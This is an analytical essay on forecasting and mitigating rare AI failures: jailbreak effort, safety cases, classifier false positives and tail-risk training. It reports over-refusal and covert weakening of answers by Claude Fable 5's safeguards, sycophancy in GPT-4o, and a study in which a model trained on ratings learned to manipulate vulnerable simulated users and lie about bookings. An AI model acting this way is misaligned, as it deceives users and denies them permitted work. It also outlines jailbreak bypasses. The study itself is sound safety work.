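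The forecast's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people come across bad queries by chance, so that the frequency of failures depends on how rare those queries are. An attacker searches for bad queries, learns from each refusal and keeps whatever works. In the example above, only one query in 100 million has a risk of 1% or more, but an attacker who finds one can keep sending it until it works. If the attacker posts it online and 100,000 people try it once each, the model will fail about 1,000 times. The forecast was for only about two dozen such queries a day.

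Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who wrote every query in advance and never adapted, and they left changes in the kind of query to later work. Their forecasts are best suited to accidental failures, and perhaps to crude misuse by people who try an obvious request and give up.

### Measuring effort instead of frequency

For attackers who do search, a more natural measure is the effort they need to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a team that tries to break their safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the team, reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This fits the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes a 40-fold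 difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but they jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all four models had the same failure rate on a random sample of queries, a forecast based on that sample would miss this difference.

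Effort measures don't give a probability. Eshra and colleagues write that red-teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is. To turn hours per jailbreak into a forecast, a developer must also know how many hours attackers will spend. If a red team needs 30 hours per jailbreak, and equally skilled attackers spend 3,000 hours a month, they should find about 100 a month. Nobody outside the attackers' circles knows how many hours they spend. The hours needed per jailbreak can fall quickly as tools improve, and they apply only to whoever finds the jailbreak first, since everyone who copies it spends a few minutes.

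*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case that a hypothetical developer could make, focusing on novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer first has experts compile a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person has got answered after each hour of work. If a safeguard would have banned someone's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one. The developer then has a curve that relates hours of effort to the number of requests answered.

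A second model converts this curve into an estimate of risk. In a simplified, invented example, 1,000 people are tempted to attempt an attack, and anyone who puts in enough hours succeeds. Without AI, an attack takes 400 hours, and 20 of the 1,000 would persist that long. With an unprotected AI model, it takes 200 hours, and 100 would persist. If evading safeguards raises that to 300 hours, perhaps 40 would persist. The unprotected model therefore adds 80 successful attacks, and the protected one adds 20. The developer then compares the added harm with a limit set in advance.

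This argument addresses the right question for deliberate misuse, and critics can challenge each of its numbers. But its estimate of people's willingness to persist comes from surveys of experts, and the answer depends heavily on it. If 80 people instead of 40 would put in 300 hours, the protected model adds 60 attacks and the safeguards achieve much less. The argument also requires red-teamers who are better than the novices they stand in for.

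Clymer and colleagues deal with shared jailbreaks by having the red team keep working after release and watch social media and black markets for new methods. The developer must also estimate how much harm could occur in the month or so it might take to respond if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

### Checking forecasts at real scale

In their tests of worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most 900-fold, from a sample of 100 queries to a deployment of 90,000. Forecasting one day of ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 from 1,000 queries would require a 2.5-million-fold extrapolation. The researchers expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but nobody has published a test at anything like this scale.

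OpenAI's work on simulated deployments suggests a way to test such forecasts. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish forecasts for one million, ten million and 100 million queries, with error ranges and a fixed way of measuring the outcome. After the release, it would score 100 million real queries, about 4% of a day's traffic at the July 2025 level. Scoring a query by the probability of a set phrase requires processing the query but not generating an answer. The developer could then sample full answers to the highest-scoring queries to estimate their risk more carefully, and do the same for some low-scoring queries to check that the quick score had not missed anything.

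A single worst query would say little about a forecast's accuracy, because the maximum of any sample depends partly on luck. Schwarzer and Niekum's approach uses the same data to test forecasts for several deployment sizes. Among 100 million queries, the highest risk tests the forecast for 100 million, the tenth highest tests the one for ten million, and the hundredth highest tests the one for a million. Repeating this for dozens of behaviours and several models would show how often the true risk falls outside the stated range, and in which direction. Most of these behaviours could be mild, such as swearing, though accurate forecasts for swearing would be only indirect evidence that forecasts for weapons are accurate.

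The developer could also keep updating the forecast during the release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, using the first million queries to predict the next ten million. A sudden jump above the forecast would be an early sign that users had begun sending a new kind of query.

Forecasts of how much effort a jailbreak takes need a separate check. A developer could publish how many hours it expects outsiders to need to find a universal jailbreak, pay for reports that include an honest log of the time spent, and record when the first universal jailbreak becomes public. If a red team predicts 1,000 hours and outsiders keep succeeding in 20, the safety case built on that prediction is wrong, even if a random sample of traffic shows few failures.

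## Whether good average ratings hide the worst failures

Developers usually choose between two versions of a model by comparing averages, such as the share of answers that users liked, and rarely by forecasting each version's worst queries. They also train models to raise similar averages. People who distrust this practice may mean that an average can't show a rare failure, that training to raise an average can leave rare failures in place, or that such training can create them. Better tests will solve the first problem, but the other two also require the developer to change the training.

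### What an average leaves out

An average can't show a rare failure, mostly because of arithmetic. Suppose users rate answers from 1 to 10 and the mean is 8. A new version of the model is just as good, except that one answer in 10,000 is a disaster and gets a 1. The mean falls by 0.0007. If ratings typically vary by two points around the mean, the developer would need about 65 million ratings of each version to distinguish that drop from chance. Someone who read 30,000 of the new version's answers looking for disasters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Averages can also hide differences between models, as with the two that tied on one answer per request but differed over 10,000.

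This example assumes that users give disastrous answers low ratings. If they like the answers that harm them, collecting more ratings won't help.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

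The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of queries, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted positively. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

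The sycophancy was mostly a broad shift that nobody had measured. OpenAI noticed it within two days of completing the release, and a few hundred queries written to test for it would probably have revealed it beforehand. A larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision, because users liked the sycophancy.

The rare extremes in this episode were in the consequences of the flattery. Flattery about a poem does little harm, but the same habit can be dangerous when someone is in a mental-health crisis or about to do something reckless. OpenAI mentions these risks but doesn't say how many people were harmed, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the damage fell on a few users.

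The evidence about what caused the sycophancy is also only suggestive. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new signal based on user feedback, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but doesn't report testing this by retraining the model without that feedback. The company has since promised to block releases over such problems even when the A/B tests look good.

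### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic has data on whether users generally like harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant might disempower its user: distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgments for them, and taking over personal decisions. A severe distortion of beliefs might mean confirming a user's delusion that the government is stalking them. Of the conversations, 0.076% had a severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day.

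The researchers then studied a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The published comparison combines moderate and severe cases, so it doesn't show how users rated the severe ones alone. In the December sample, about 7,200 conversations had a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 1,100 of those would have been severe. If the rated conversations had a similar mix, the high ratings come mostly from moderate cases.

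A second comparison, closer to the worst outcomes, covers conversations whose transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. The low-rated conversations often included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. Users therefore seem to give low ratings when they notice the harm, but not when they mistake it for help.

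These correlations come only from people who chose to leave a rating. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the pattern suggests that even very bad answers don't always get a thumbs down.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and supplies the reward during training. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers created 360 conversations likely to draw out disempowering answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these samples, and the share of disempowering answers among those selected barely changed.

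This supports the claim that optimising a general score can leave a particular failure in place. It is also evidence against the idea that such a score strongly encourages the failure, as raw user ratings might. The evidence is limited because the grader was noisy, the conversations were artificial, and picking the best of 32 answers is much weaker optimisation than full training.

### A model that learned to harm 2% of its users

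An early experiment with simulated users supports the claim that training can create rare failures. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

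In the first test, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use in therapy-like chats and telling users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. It still did this when the researchers removed the hints about gullibility but left some other difference between the groups.

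A simplified calculation shows why training on user ratings would favour a model that harms the most vulnerable users. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total, and they give harmful encouragement a thumbs up and good advice a thumbs down, while the other 98% do the opposite. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes gets 100%.

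The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. In the therapy setting this hardly reduced the harm, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data.
- They had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

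Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores of models that were still harmful, which could give a developer false confidence.

The simulation makes harmful behavior easier to learn than it would be in practice. Every therapy conversation was about a harmful temptation, but most real conversations aren't. User ratings were the only reward in the basic experiments, while companies combine them with other signals. The simulated users were also more predictable than people, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their other settings as unrealistic. They didn't experiment on real users because of the cost and ethical problems.

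Two per cent is also not very rare. The researchers saw little sign of the effect fading at smaller shares, but a model has less chance to learn a behaviour that is rewarded in only one conversation in a million. The experiment shows that training on ratings can create a hidden failure. Sharma and colleagues show that real users reward some harmful answers, which is one condition for such a failure, but they don't show that one has occurred in a commercial model.

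### When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

In these experiments the reward was wrong about a particular group of users. A theoretical result concerns rewards that are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model built on people's judgments. Since those scores are imperfect, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Training then maximises:

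average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the original's. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. Keeping the new model close to the original is meant to limit how much it can exploit the reward's mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL penalty arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than the original model.

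A model can raise its average reward with almost no KL penalty by very rarely giving absurdly overrated answers. Suppose the original model's answers score above t with probability 1/t², a power law. The new model behaves the same way, except that it gives answers scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 instead of one time in a million. This raises the average reward by about 20 points, and the KL divergence from the original is about 0.08. If the new model instead gives answers scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the average still rises by about 20 points, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. Making the overrated answers rarer and more extreme can shrink the penalty towards zero while keeping the whole gain.

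This doesn't work with a light tail, such as an exponential one. Extreme scores are so unlikely under the original model that making them more common requires a large KL divergence. Adding 20 points in the same way takes a KL divergence of about 20, however extreme the scores. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to how useful the answers are, weakening the penalty lets the best-scoring model become as useful as you like.

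The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. An answer with an absurdly high score may also be useless rather than dangerous. The researchers tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Producing the best such text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of about 13.

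A developer can rule out this kind of failure by capping the reward. A thumbs-up rating is already capped, so the theorem doesn't explain how the model learned to target 2% of simulated users. In that case the errors were small but closely related to who was asking. As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, real errors probably aren't independent of usefulness, so light tails alone don't make a reward safe to optimise.

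### Training on the worst answers

One remedy is to change what the training optimises. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average reward with CVaR, which here means the average reward of the lowest-scoring answers, up to a chosen share of the total. Training starts with every answer, so that the model learns what a good one looks like, then gradually drops the best-scoring answers until only the worst remain.

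In one task, GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the reviews with the most negative openings, the average score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The gap between the last two scores is only about twice its likely error, because results varied a lot between the three training runs. In two tasks on avoiding toxic text, the risk-averse version's lead was smaller but much more consistent.

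These figures are also evidence that average-based training improves results in the tail. Across the three tasks, ordinary RLHF achieved 67% to 79% of the improvement that the risk-averse version did. In a single run with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, it achieved 74%.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained copies of Pythia-70M, a tiny model with 70 million parameters, on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of answers. Training on the worst 90% is close to training on the average. In the table, higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

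| Task and answers scored | Original model | Trained on worst 90% | Trained on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm, worst 20% | −2.83 | 5.57 | 8.48 |
| Avoiding harm, worst 80% | −2.38 | 8.74 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding toxic text, worst 20% | −0.460 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Avoiding toxic text, worst 80% | −0.400 | −0.094 | −0.086 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 20% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 80% | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

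In the two safety tasks, near-average training improved the worst answers a good deal. Training on the worst 10% improved them further, and it also did slightly better than near-average training on the broader set of answers.

In the film reviews, by contrast, near-average training made the reviews more positive overall but the worst fifth less positive than before any training. The scores varied so much between the five runs that this drop could be partly chance. But the score for the worst fifth fell steadily, from 0.66 to 0.29, as the share of answers used in training rose from 10% to 90%. This is some evidence that optimising something close to an average can make the worst outputs worse even without misleading user ratings, though the damage here was limited to a few negative film reviews.

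Liu and colleagues also trained one model with an adjustable setting, so that a developer could ask for more caution in medical advice than in fiction. At a setting not used in training, the model scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of answers in the harm task, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that setting.

None of these experiments tests failures that are rare by the standards of a widely used chatbot. The worst 10% of answers are easy to collect, but to train on the worst one in a million, a developer would have to generate and score a million answers for each one it used. The scores also came from automatic raters, and the models may simply have learned to produce answers that those raters score highly.

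Training on the tail can even make a model more harmful if the scores are wrong. In the therapy simulation, a model that gave everyone good advice would get its worst ratings from the 2% who wanted encouragement to do harm. Using CVaR on those ratings would push the model harder towards giving that encouragement. Concentrating on the worst scores makes sense only if the scores reflect the harm.

### Choosing answers and instructions by their tails

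Other methods leave the model alone and control what reaches the user. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a sample of answers that people have rated for harm to set a cut-off for an automatic rater. The method has four steps:

1. For each query in the sample, generate several answers and have both people and the automatic rater score them.
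2. For each possible cut-off, keep the answers that the automatic rater scores below it, and record the worst human score among them.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst scores across all the queries, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off at which the result, and the result at every lower cut-off, stays within the developer's limit.

In use, the system either generates answers until one falls below the cut-off or declines to answer. With a large enough sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the true CVaR is within the limit. This holds even if the automatic rater agrees poorly with people, but poor agreement makes the system slower. If a quarter of the answers to a query pass, the system needs four attempts on average.

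The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B on 10,000 queries likely to produce toxic text, using 60% to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. The method kept the CVaR within the limit for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. To save money, they used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it as the automatic rater, so the test confirms the statistics but doesn't show how well the method works with human ratings.

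The guarantee also applies only if future queries resemble the sample, and an attacker's queries won't. The worst 10% of 6,000 queries is 600 cases, which is enough for a decent estimate, but a sample of 6,000 would probably contain no one-in-100,000 cases.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to the instructions a business gives a model. Businesses usually choose the instructions with the best average results. This method instead calculates an upper limit on the tail risk of each candidate, rejects those whose limit is above a chosen threshold, and picks the most helpful of the rest. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works with commercial models.

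In the paper's illustration, a company combines five instructions with five sample exchanges to make 25 candidate prompts. It wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers will have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method can also limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), which, unlike the 92.5% quantile, would account for how toxic the other 7.5% of answers are.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

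Liu and colleagues' comparison comes close to the right experiment, because the copies differed only in how much of the tail they trained on. A fuller version would also vary who supplies the scores. A developer could train four copies of one model on the same queries, two with users' ratings and two with ratings from careful reviewers who check for harm. Within each pair, one copy would train on the average score and the other on the worst 1% of scores. The developer would then compare all four with the original model on a fixed set of queries, with a separate judge scoring many answers per query.

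If a copy trained on average scores gets better ratings but fails on the same queries as often as the original, the training has left rare failures in place. If it fails on queries that the original handled safely, the training has created new failures. If this happens only in the copies that learned from users, the ratings are at fault rather than the averaging. If the copy with the best average rating also has the largest number of rare failures, a developer who chose by average rating would have picked the wrong model.

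The test would need to be large to detect a rise in the failure rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. With 100,000 answers per copy, the expected counts are 10 and 20, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With 300,000, they are 30 and 60, a clear difference. The developer should also repeat each training run several times, because the film-review results varied so much. Reducing the share of users who reward harmful answers from 2% to 0.2% and 0.02% would show where the model stops learning to target those users. A company that already stores users' ratings could do this without releasing any of the copies to the public.

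## What safeguards against rare queries cost ordinary users

The rarer dangerous queries are, the larger the share of a safeguard's alarms that are false. Suppose that one query in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 90% of dangerous queries and flags 0.05% of harmless ones, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged. Out of ten million queries, the classifier would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 5,090 flags, or 1.8%, would be correct.

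If b is the base rate, s the share of dangerous queries that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is:

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to the same classifier at four base rates, again for ten million queries.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |
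| One in 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| One in 100,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| One in a million | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

If a developer tested this classifier on a set in which half the queries were dangerous, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. That figure would be a very poor guide to real traffic, where dangerous queries are rare.

The developer can also move the threshold for flagging a query. The next table uses invented but plausible figures for a base rate of one in 100,000.

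| Threshold | Dangerous queries caught, out of 100 | Harmless queries flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| Middle | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Low | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more dangerous queries and adds 4,500 false flags, or 225 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches eight more and adds 95,000 false flags, or about 12,000 for each. The second change makes sense only if a dangerous query does at least 12,000 times as much harm on average as a false flag. That might be true of queries about biological weapons but is certainly not true of queries that lead to rude answers.

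At the middle threshold, one harmless query in 2,000 gets a false flag. If these flags were spread evenly, someone who sent ten queries a day would get one about every 200 days and might never notice a pattern. But false flags cluster around subjects that resemble dangerous ones. If they were all on the 1% of queries about biology and computer security, one in 20 of those queries would get a flag, and someone who sent ten of them a day would get one every two days. Developers call the refusal of harmless queries over-refusal.

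### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. To offer similar abilities to everyone, it added classifiers to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a query, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. According to the launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

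The biology filter was the broadest. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of queries related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, and they beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry queries to Opus 4.8.

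The filters caught harmless queries, as Anthropic had warned they would. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions that users couldn't ask Fable about its own system card. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The founder of a company that routes queries between models later told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

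The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that users couldn't see. Claude Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to some queries about building advanced AI models, without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics, including some who usually side with the company, called it secret sabotage. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make these safeguards visible.

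A hidden false positive can do much more damage than a visible one. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the query or try another model, but a programmer who unknowingly gets deliberately weakened code might spend days looking for the fault. Outsiders also can't count hidden false positives. Hiding a safeguard has some value because it denies attackers the feedback they get from a visible block. But if it affected 0.03% of traffic, ten million queries would include 3,000 secretly weakened answers, and users would have reason to doubt many of the others.

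### Why Anthropic withdrew the model

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order required the company to cut off access for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

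The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives the same account of the cause, but the judgement that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in that conclusion.

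Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless queries more often during routine coding and debugging. If the company is right that attackers could get anything the method gave them from weaker models, then the fix disrupted ordinary programmers' work while preventing very little harm.

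The suspension probably inconvenienced users more than the fallbacks did. Anyone who wanted Fable 5 during those 19 days had to use another model. At a rate of 5%, fallbacks would take 380 days to affect as many sessions. A company that can lose its best product over one bypass has a strong reason to make its filters broader than the danger alone would justify.

### The safety margin

Many of Fable 5's false positives were deliberate. To be more certain of blocking dangerous queries, Anthropic also blocks a band of harmless and low-risk ones, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic divides cybersecurity queries into four groups. "Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

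| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
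| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for certificates | Allow, though the margin catches some |

A wide margin catches more of the dangerous queries that look almost harmless, and it also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives every harmful query a suspicion score of at least 80 out of 100, and a certain jailbreak lowers any score by 25. A harmful query that would have scored 80 now scores 55, so the classifier misses it if the threshold is 70 but still blocks it if the threshold is 50. With the threshold at 50, the jailbreak would let through a query that originally scored 60, but that query was probably harmless.

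The classifier blocks every harmless query that scores in the margin between 50 and 70, even when no one is attempting a jailbreak. A stronger jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 would get past both thresholds. Anthropic believed in June that the jailbreaks reported by then had reached only queries in or near the margin.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, mainly to release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. That estimate seems about right, since the improved classifier arrived on August 7, 59 days after the launch.

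### How the filters became narrower

The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing across its products. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, listed harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

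Researchers gained much less. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company explained that beneficial and harmful work can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

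Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure is probably the August cut reported again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Two successive cuts of 85% would have left about 2% of the original fallbacks.

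Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than Fable 5 because it was better at hacking. Anthropic says it still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, which is possible if the classifier has become better at telling dangerous queries from harmless ones. Anthropic had also decided to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

Fable 5.2 arrived on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks belong to these two groups, those figures imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Blocked cybersecurity queries still go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology queries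 to Opus 5.

If Anthropic tested similar traffic each time, biology fallbacks have fallen to about 9% of their original level. But Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, so a student may see almost no fallbacks while a virologist sees nearly as many as in June.

### What the 5% average leaves out

Independent testers of Fable 5 in June got figures very different from Anthropic's overall average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several of these figures.

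| What was measured | Share that fell back or got a refusal |
|---|---|
| All sessions, in Anthropic's early data | Under 5% |
| Tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible. If 4% of sessions were about biology or security, and all of those and no others fell back, the average would be 4%. Difficult science is far more common in the benchmarks than in everyday conversations, so the benchmarks overstate how much the safeguards affect most people. For a working biologist, though, the last row is probably a better estimate than the first.

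An average can hide such a loss almost completely. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

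### Whether fallback makes false positives cheap

The GPQA result is also good evidence for fallback, since Opus 4.8 answered enough of the blocked questions to bring the score back to 93%. A biology student who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead loses very little.

The loss appears to be larger on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on tasks with many steps, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may have been harder, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the switch.

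Fallback also works less smoothly for some users. Developers who reach Fable 5 through the API, the interface for building software on top of a model, got a plain refusal unless they had set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page about the related models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, describes other costs:

- After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect many answers.
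- The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a web page or file can trigger a fallback even when the user's own words are harmless.
- Anthropic charges for some blocked queries, including those that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks, and that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges.

Mowshowitz defends the launch on the grounds that the realistic alternative was to wait, which would have given users Opus 100% of the time instead of about 5%. This is a strong argument because Opus 4.8 remained available and nobody had to use Fable. Even a biologist whose every question fell back to Opus was roughly as well off as the day before the launch.

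But the argument justifies broad filters only until better ones are available. Once Anthropic had the August classifier, keeping the old one would have hurt users for little benefit. The argument also doesn't justify the hidden safeguard, because users who don't know that an answer is weaker can't choose Opus instead.

### Vetted access for specialists

Anthropic mainly accommodates specialists by checking who they are and then relaxing the filters. On October 6 it expanded its programme for security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1 and later models. A similar programme covers the life sciences. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

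Vetting eases the base-rate problem. The opening example had 5,000 false flags and 90 correct ones. If vetted specialists had sent 4,000 of the wrongly flagged queries, and Anthropic stopped filtering those people, the share of correct flags would rise from 1.8% to 8.3%. The remaining users would get the same protection. This assumes that no attacker passes the vetting or steals a vetted account. Vetted accounts become more attractive targets as the filters for everyone else improve.

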